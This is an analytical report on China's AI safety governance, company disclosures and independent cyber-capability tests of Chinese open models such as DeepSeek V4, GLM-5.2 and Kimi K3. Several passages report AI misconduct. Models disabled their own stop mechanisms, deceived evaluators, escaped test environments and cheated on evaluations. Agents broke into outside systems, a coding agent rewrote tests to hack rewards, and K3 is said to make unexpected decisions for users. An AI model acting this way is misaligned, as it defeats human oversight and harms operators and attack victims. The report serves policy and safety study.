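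On misuse, 3.0 emphasizes hacking. An attacker can now start a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language, and defences that rely on fixed rules may fail against attacks that adapt. An agent with a legitimate task may also decide to attack a system that obstructs it. The person who gave it the task may have meant no harm, so a rule against malicious users wouldn't prevent this.

TC260 is fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It accepts that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't update every copy. It criticises closed models because their developers set the safety rules alone, outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. Both sets of criticisms are fair, although the criticism of closed models is convenient for China, whose leading companies publish their models' weights.

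The countermeasures have been much weaker than the warnings. For open models, version 2.0 offered one sentence, saying that developers and others should strengthen their assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying but consider the official acknowledgement of the risk a real advance. Version 2.0 also repeated the advice to exclude weapons data from training. This would help against a model that recites what it has learned, but the same document warned about models that look up documents while they work, and these can find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

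Version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but version 3.0 describes models that disabled the mechanism meant to stop them. An off switch is useful only if the model can't reach it, for example because it cuts the power or network connection from a separate machine. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own computers, they control that switch, not the original developer.

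The Framework includes some risks that the English word "safety" would not usually cover. TC260 has listed foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk since version 1.0, and in version 3.0 it accuses "individual countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to block supplies of chips, software and tools. Losing a supplier can leave a system unmaintained, but a Western official who agreed to discuss "the inherent safety risks of AI" on the Framework's terms would find that they include American chip policy.

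### Grading a hypothetical agent

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework include a scheme for grading risks by what a system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it (Appendix 1 in version 3.0). *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

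Suppose a company sells an agent to a regional electricity grid operator. The agent reads fault reports, writes repairs to the control software and installs them on live servers at night.

1. Use: a bad repair could cut off power to homes and hospitals, which points to one of the top two levels.
2. Level of intelligence: the agent plans several steps ahead, writes code and uses other software without help. This also points upwards.
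3. Scale: only one operator uses the agent, but millions of people may depend on that operator. This is serious, though less so than if every grid in the country ran the same agent.

A reasonable grade would be major risk, the fourth level. If the company sold the agent to most of China's grid operators, one fault could affect all of them at once, and the grade should rise to extremely serious. If another company used the same model to summarise office meetings, the risk would probably be low.

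The scheme leaves a lot to judgement, so another assessor could defend a different grade. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 version rather high-level and bureaucratic. TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI applications.

The scheme works best for a finished product with known users. A developer that publishes weights can't say how many people will use the model or for what, so two of the three factors have no clear value. An experimental agent in a laboratory would score low on scale, even if it could break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A grading standard that covered these cases would have to give more weight to what a model can do.

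### Controls on agents

The grade is supposed to determine how strict the controls are. Appendix 2 of 3.0 applies this idea to agents. The Korean news site OhmyNews, in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), compares the appendix to the way a company hires an employee, delegates work, approves important decisions and takes back the keys when the employee leaves.

For the grid agent, the appendix's main controls would work like this:

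- The operator gives the agent a unique identity, so that the logs distinguish its actions from those of staff and other agents.
- The agent gets only the permissions its task requires (the "least privilege" principle). It might read fault reports and change a test server but have no access to billing records.
- An engineer approves high-risk operations, such as installing a repair on a live server.
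- When the operator retires the agent, it cancels the agent's passwords and stops any processes still running.

These are sensible precautions from ordinary computer security, and they deal with common failures. In an example from a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* (2026), an administrator's agent keeps a login key in its memory, and an ordinary user persuades the agent to create an unauthorised account with it. Separate identities and narrow permissions would make this much harder.

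Human approval is less reliable. The same analysis describes a finance assistant that recommends an urgent payment based on a forged invoice, and a manager who approves it because the explanation sounds right. If a model can also deceive evaluators, as TC260 says some models have done, the engineer at the grid operator needs a way to check the repair without relying on the agent's account of it.

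Before Appendix 2 appeared, China had already issued a document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and a general policy on agents. The CAC, the planning ministry and the industry ministry issued the policy on 8 May 2026, and it covers both promoting agents and keeping them safe. According to The Standard, the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. It also says that companies should tell users about an agent's autonomous decisions and that users should keep the final say.

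The Framework lists "operational loss of control" alongside engineering problems, so the phrase most naturally means that a working agent stops doing what its operator intended, for example by deleting files it should have copied. That failure is more common than an AI seeking power, and a company can prepare for it with logs, limits and backups. The two risks are related, because an operator who can't stop a misbehaving office agent would have little chance of stopping a more capable one.

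The policy's Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism published with a translation, presents the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour as something for the industry to develop. This appears in a passage on better tools for building agents. The Standard describes it more strongly, saying the policy requires developers to improve these abilities. The policy calls safety a "bottom-line" requirement and supports mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, media and public security. But it is a policy document, as the analysis on Mondaq notes, and a developer would need a later standard or rule to know exactly what to do.

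In September 2026 The Standard reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard's value will depend on its scope and its tests. It won't cover a developer's internal experiments if it applies only to agents on sale to the public. And if it requires a written safety policy but no tests of how the agent behaves, a company could comply without learning much about its product.

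### How seriously Beijing takes the danger

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He also asked the authorities to watch AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the Framework's three classes. Officials now have good reason to treat loss of control as an approved subject, although Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover anything from a rogue model to a misleading chatbot.

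Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was more specific than Xi. The Standard reported that on 1 September she warned about frontier models that escape test environments, evade safety limits and attack real systems. Her warning is better evidence than the speech because it describes a particular failure and comes from the regulator that could demand tests for it.

On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He fears American models in hostile hands, which is a reason to strengthen Chinese defences, but we can't tell from this whether he would slow down a Chinese laboratory.

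The Chinese government has been willing to delay AI products despite the commercial cost. In 2023, companies postponed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The government has taken no comparable action over loss of control.

The clearest evidence that loss of control ranks low is a November 2025 report by CAICT, which ordered AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) a "medium-low priority". It judged the possible harm very severe, but thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are likely, although less severe.

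This is a reasonable way to divide up this year's inspections but a poor way to prepare for irreversible harm, because the priority rises only once the harm has become likely, and safeguards take time to develop. CAICT partly recognised this and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), CAICT also described AI defences as still exploratory and safety testing as increasingly difficult.

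The ranking shouldn't settle the argument about Beijing's views. CAICT doesn't speak for the CAC, and it published the report before the break-ins of 2026. CAICT has since added deception and loss of control to its test topics. The report also dealt with a more distant form of the danger than the misbehaving agents in 3.0, so an official could accept the ranking and still want strict controls on agents now.

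Two other documents from November 2025 suggest that Chinese experts were paying more attention to AI's dangers than the leadership was. A committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments and stop the deployment of models. But the newsletter AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. The central government's white paper on arms control said that the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses, were increasingly prominent, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters didn't mention dangers from AI. The newsletter suggests that the government may have included the chemical risks simply to highlight a workshop on chemicals that China had helped to host.

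On balance, official concern about misuse and loss of control looks genuine, and it has grown since 2025, especially about agents and cyberattacks. China has its own networks to protect, so it has reason to worry about these dangers regardless of its diplomatic aims. But preventing loss of control is still a lower priority than controlling political content, for which tests with pass marks are compulsory, and than spreading AI through the economy, which Beijing is promoting. A firm whose Chinese supplier claims to follow Framework 3.0 should ask which countermeasures it has adopted and request the test results, because the claim alone is weak evidence. Some developers have published their own safety frameworks, which the firm can check in the same way.

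### Turning guidance into duty

The quickest change would be to amend the filing standard, GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 could add questions about weapons, persistent attacks on safeguards and tests of agents' behaviour without waiting for a new law. The amendment wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally.

The mandatory agent standard could reach further if its drafters also apply it to agents in development. To have much effect, it would need to specify what behaviour it prohibits, how to test for that behaviour and who checks the result. The grading scheme could become binding if energy or finance regulators required particular controls at each level.

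China would also need better tests. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, has said that the country urgently needs regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. His remarks, published by the state broadcaster 央广网 in its report on 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), are a useful admission because his centre helped to write the document. Li Yangchun, a researcher at another drafting body, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Only the spot checks would give the state its own evidence, and to make them officials would need staff and equipment able to test a frontier model.

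Courts might give the Framework practical force sooner. The Supreme People's Court has told judges to consider what precautions an AI developer took, and they could use the Framework as a list of reasonable precautions. If they did, developers would have a financial reason to follow it. But developers would feel that pressure only after someone had been harmed and sued, so it would be of little use against a catastrophe.

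None of these measures would clearly let the government stop a dangerous project before launch. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions that prevent abuse. He would add this "safety valve" after China passes a general AI law.

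## What Chinese developers do about safety

China doesn't yet oblige developers to test their models for weapons help or loss of control, so each company largely decides for itself what to do about these dangers. Outsiders can learn a good deal about that decision from the documents a company publishes with a model. Five questions cover most of what a buyer or an analyst needs to know:

1. Does the company have a written risk framework? A useful one names the dangers, says which test results would worry the company and commits it to a response.
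2. Does the company test for dangerous capabilities before release? The tests should cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and what the model does when it works as an agent.
3. Does it publish the results, with enough about the method for a specialist to find fault with them?
4. Do the results change the release? Signs of this include a delay, a withheld feature or restricted access after the tests.
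5. Can an outsider check the claims, by running the weights or by testing the model before launch?

The fourth question is probably the most revealing, because a company can write a framework with little effort but loses money when it delays or restricts a product.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows what good answers look like. Beam's developer rated the model's risk of loss of control "Limited" under a written framework, because testers could still follow its reasoning and audits rarely drew out bad behaviour. When they did, the behaviour served the task rather than the model's own survival. The developer also found that Beam's awareness of being tested had "not blatantly undermined" the results. That is a low bar, but readers can see it and object to it. To test Beam's hacking ability, the developer used 50 practice break-ins supplied by Irregular, a security company.

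### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to CAICT, published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models and advance research on frontier safety.

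CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks abroad, presented a revised version of the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares the two texts. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. It doesn't define the frontier risks, and it no longer mentions agents or robots. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE signed for the first time.

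It is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by the pledge, so customers shouldn't assume that it does. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round, whereas Concordia AI says that five newcomers joined the original 17 and mentions no departure. Even if DeepSeek did drop out, that would reveal little about what it tests, because the pledge was never legally binding.

CAICT has also collected examples of how companies carry out the commitments, and the alliance's website summarises 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them rather generic, with little detail about any individual company. They may help a start-up setting up its first safety team, but a buyer can't use them to find out whether Alibaba tested a particular Qwen model.

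Some Chinese companies had already made a more demanding promise. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, to define what level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

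AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also said that the 17-company pledge closely mirrors the Seoul text. The two overlap in subject, but none of the six Chinese commitments sets a point at which a company must stop, which was the most valuable part of the Seoul text.

### The Shanghai framework

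Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI supplied what the pledges lack in July 2025, when they published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that models carry out without adequate human control
- deception and scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities
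- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI systems.

The framework sets two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an unacceptable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line as usual and keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. Assessors place a model by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. The underlying idea is that capability and safety should rise together, which Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls the "45-degree law" after the line they would trace on a graph.

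The two organisations then tested 18 leading Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. The testers couldn't rule out that most models had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. They said a firmer answer would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen.

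These results gave a reasonable picture of mid-2025, but the reassuring finding on cyberattacks is now badly out of date. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a far more capable open model. The method has held up better, because the laboratory used Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI developed, and foreign specialists can therefore compare its work with their own fairly easily. However, the framework is only a guideline, and the laboratory cannot enforce its red lines.

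### Practice at four companies

DeepSeek has published the most useful safety tests of the four. Its first paper on R1, in January 2025, included none, but the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* that September included a detailed safety assessment. DeepSeek rated the model's safety without external risk controls as moderate, similar to that of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher with those controls running. It also acknowledged that attackers could get the model to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that anyone could weaken the safeguards by training the open weights further.

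Few companies make such frank admissions about their own products. But these appeared eight months after R1's weights, too late to help anyone decide whether to download the model when it came out. They also deal more with harmful answers than with how agents behave.

DeepSeek has since worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests may rewrite the tests instead. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents. This work is relevant to loss of control because a model that learns to cheat in training may also cheat its users or assessors. DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to do it anyway, since customers won't pay for an agent that fakes its results.

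ByteDance has reportedly formed a department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says that it ranks alongside Seed, which builds ByteDance's models, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. Its head is Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The rank matters because a safety manager who reports to the head of a product will find it hard to delay that product.

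The department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards and checks quality. This work could include removing weapons material from the data, but none of the reported tasks involves testing for dangerous capabilities. Colville reported in October that ByteDance was expanding its AI safety testing, which would be a better sign if the company published the tests.

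Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. A developer that opens its hosted service before publishing the weights can watch how people misuse the model while it can still correct or withdraw it. Staging is therefore one of the few safety measures that work for an open model, and Z.ai's use of it is the most promising measure among the four companies. But companies also stage releases for technical reasons. Moonshot held back K3's weights after launch, saying it was working with partners to "align technical details". To judge whether Z.ai staged its release for safety, an analyst would need to know which test results the company waited for and what result would have stopped the next stage.

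Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking in October 2026, according to Concordia AI. The company evidently accepts that its models can help attackers. However, it had already published K3's weights in July, so the restriction came too late for copies of that model.

### The Kimi K3 documents

K3 is a good test of the five questions because Moonshot AI presented it as the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Moonshot published the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), on 16 July. The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, accompanies the weights.

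| Question | What the launch post and model card contain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk framework | No mention of one | No |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 45 benchmarks, none of them presented as a safety test | Not shown |
| Published results | Counts of refusals by three American models, but not by K3 | No |
| Effect on the release | A date for the weights, with no safety condition attached | None visible |
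| Outside checks | Downloadable weights | Yes, at a cost |

The closest thing to a safety warning is the second of three limitations at the end of the launch post, headed "Excessive proactiveness". Moonshot says that because it trained K3 for long, difficult tasks, the model "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. It advises customers who need an agent to stay within set limits to write stricter instructions. Firms that plan to give K3 access to live systems should take this warning seriously, but Moonshot doesn't report how often K3 oversteps, what it did when it overstepped, or how well stricter instructions work.

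The Shanghai framework treats AI research without adequate human control as a danger that needs thresholds. The post also says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can train other models, the model card gives K3 a score of 36.6, compared with 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot thus measured part of the relevant ability, but it published the score as a selling point and did not describe how its staff supervised the work.

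In a footnote to the model card, Moonshot reports how often rival models refused or were blocked from tasks in its in-house coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, some involving cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and handed 13 to a fallback model. GPT-5.5 refused three, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked ten. Moonshot discloses this because refusals affect the scores, which is fair to its rivals, but it gives no refusal figure for K3. K3 scored 72.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8. If the ten blocked tasks counted as failures, and Sol would otherwise have completed them at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 74. (The launch post puts the blocked share at 10 per cent, which would give 72.) Sol's safeguards may therefore account for much or all of K3's lead.

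Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), followed on 27 July. Its abstract covers architecture, efficiency and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). NVIDIA's own card for the model lists K3's testing data and testing properties as "undisclosed". A buyer would need to check the full report for safety tests before reaching a verdict.

UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched it but before it released the weights (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, TechInformed reports. Moonshot then published the weights. It may have considered the finding and judged the risk acceptable, but if so, it gave no reasons in the model card.

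K3 does much better on outside checks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy that Irregular ran itself, without relying on Moonshot's servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, so few organisations can do the same, but a government or a large bank could. Such checks are thorough, but they begin only after the weights are public.

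### What American developers publish

The leading American developers do better on the first three questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks with thresholds, and their major releases usually come with long reports, often called system cards, on biology, hacking and autonomous behaviour. They also work on common methods through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum's first report on applying such frameworks to a single danger, recommends that companies weigh the benefits for defenders as well as the risks, because many hacking skills help both attackers and defenders.

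American developers have a mixed record of keeping their safety promises. Google had promised openness about its testing, but published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro only about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish it within three months, but took about six. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a release by a developer in China or elsewhere could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards.

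American companies also choose their own thresholds and mostly judge their own test results. Having a safety framework doesn't always prevent accidents. OpenAI had a framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can't run the weights of the strongest American models, so they depend on the access the developer grants.

Even so, American developers disclose much more. Their system cards usually make a claim about biological weapons that readers can challenge, while K3's launch post and model card make no such claim. Some American pledges also now have legal force, because a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

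### Do Chinese firms test less, or only publish less?

The simplest explanation for the thin documents is that Chinese companies do little testing for catastrophic risks. Moonshot reported results on 45 benchmarks in its model card, so it is willing to publish results in general. It would also have a reason to publish a good safety result, which would help it sell to foreign banks and governments.

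Defenders of the companies reply that Chinese firms report to regulators, not to the public. This argument has some merit, since a company needn't publish the assessment it files, and state-backed testers see results that the companies don't publicize. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and put two in its high-risk class. DeepSeek's experience with *Nature* also suggests that a Chinese company can produce a serious safety assessment when somebody requires one.

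A company may also have good reasons to keep bad results private. If Moonshot announced that K3 was excellent at breaking into networks, it would invite restrictions from the US and Chinese governments. A developer's silence is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't run tests than it would be for an ordinary product.

But the reply holds only for the risks that regulators ask about. Because of the gaps in the filing tests, a company could report fully and honestly to the CAC without mentioning whether its model helps with weapons or how its agents behave. CAICT's newer benchmark covers these risks, but companies don't need a CAICT grade to release a model.

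The K3 episode is also hard to reconcile with a thorough programme of private tests. British and American officials found within days that the safeguards didn't stop offensive hacking, and a competent test at Moonshot would probably have shown the same. The company either didn't run one or released the model despite the result, and either would give a buyer reason to worry.

Chinese developers test how their models handle political and other ordinary content far more than their public documents show, because the law requires it. Most of them probably test less than the leading American companies for risks involving weapons, hacking and loss of control, although DeepSeek's work on reward hacking and Z.ai's staged release suggest that some are doing more than they did in 2024.

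A firm considering a Chinese supplier can find out whether the supplier tests its models privately or not at all. The firm can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the results of pre-release tests on hacking, weapons and agents, with the test dates and the name of the person who approved the release. A supplier that tests privately should be able to produce these fairly quickly. If the supplier offers its filing number instead, the firm should assume that nobody ran the tests, and either run its own or keep the model away from sensitive systems.

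## What independent tests of Chinese models show

Independent testers have examined Chinese models more closely for hacking than for any other danger. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were roughly four to seven months behind the leading American ones at hacking, and the Chinese models' safeguards barely slowed the testers down. Outsiders know much less about the risks of loss of control or of the models helping people make biological weapons.

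### Reading a test

Testers can measure a model's capability by, for example, giving it 70 hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. They measure its safeguards by asking for harmful help and counting how often it refuses. A model with no safeguards may still be useless to a criminal if it can't write a working attack, and a very capable model may be fairly safe as long as it keeps refusing harmful requests.

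A model's refusal rate depends heavily on which prompts it is tested with. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that 40 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful biology prompts in a set called SciKnowEval. On another set, SOSBench-Bio, only 15 per cent of models refused that many, and 35 per cent refused fewer than 20 per cent. A developer could truthfully cite either result. Refusal rates also depend on whether testers use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, because a model that refuses a plain request may answer a disguised one.

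A host's filters and bans don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who have the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training too. So for an open-weight model, the capability score is the better guide to what a determined attacker could get from it, while a refusal test of the hosted chatbot is more relevant to an ordinary customer.

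Capability scores depend on how long testers let a model work, which they usually limit by capping the number of tokens (fragments of text) it reads and writes. UK AISI has found that raising the cap changes both measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve, so a failure often means only that the model didn't succeed within the cap. The institute also found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before they count it as a success.

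### DeepSeek from 2025 to V4

CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and concluded that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. But it also found that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. DeepSeek has since replaced the models CAISI tested, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline.

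In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Six of the nine show the pattern.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
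| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 nearly matched the American models in mathematics and science but fell well behind on the last three benchmarks. In software, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified test and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. The private result is probably the better guide to how V4 handles unfamiliar work, because developers can tune a model for a public test and its questions can leak into training data.

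CAISI combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. It reports capability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by more than twelve, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

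CAISI plotted such scores against release dates and estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for those results and V4 did well on them, so the company could have reached that figure without falsifying anything. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out a fault in its own setup.

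CAISI's evaluation of V4 covered capability and cost but not safeguards, so it can't show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the 285 challenges. An analyst interested in cyberattacks would do better to rely on tests designed to study them.

### Hacking tests of three open models

UK AISI published such tests in July 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to eight that usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

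The institute also built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to finish. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

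UK AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also get stuck on a range because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. But a real intruder also has to follow a long plan, so the ranges probably resemble a real attack more closely than the short tasks do.

Safeguards made little difference in either kind of test. V4 occasionally refused a short task, but its refusals didn't prevent the institute from testing it. The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. The price of one Opus run would therefore buy about 70 V4 runs. The extra runs would help only if V4 sometimes succeeded, and it did worse on this range than GLM-5.2, which on average got stuck about a third of the way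 through.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 went further. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on the same range and on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards writing an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack a computer. The scores here are rounded from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives them to one decimal place.

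| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network was much easier to attack than a well-run bank would be, because it had no defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate route to the target.

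K3's one success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, and its true success rate on this range could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. Even a modest rate may be enough for an attacker, because one completed attack would harm a victim. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, ten independent attempts have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). K3's average of 17 steps, about half of the attack, can therefore understate the risk.

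The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. K3 attempted every task with its safeguards in place. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the American models' advantage is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest. Moonshot's own coding benchmark, in which safeguards blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work, is consistent with this. But nobody has published a test that compares K3 and the public American products on the same attacks with all safeguards on.

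### How many months behind

These tests give several figures for the capability lag, and news reports often quote one without explaining what it measures. The first figure in the table comes from CAISI and the rest come from UK AISI.

| Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
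| DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| Open models of January to September 2025 and closed models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |

UK AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 exactly. It understates how far V4 lagged, since V4 did worse on the range than a second-rank model released seven months earlier. The narrowing of the gap since 2025 is based on the best open model available at each time, so it doesn't mean that every Chinese developer is catching up.

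An overall lag can't be used as a measure of the lag in hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used other organisations' data to put the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The later range for hacking is almost identical, but it covers different models and a different mixture of tasks. The comparisons also differ because CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI compares open models with closed ones. These groupings mostly overlap while the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but an American company could change that by releasing a strong open model.

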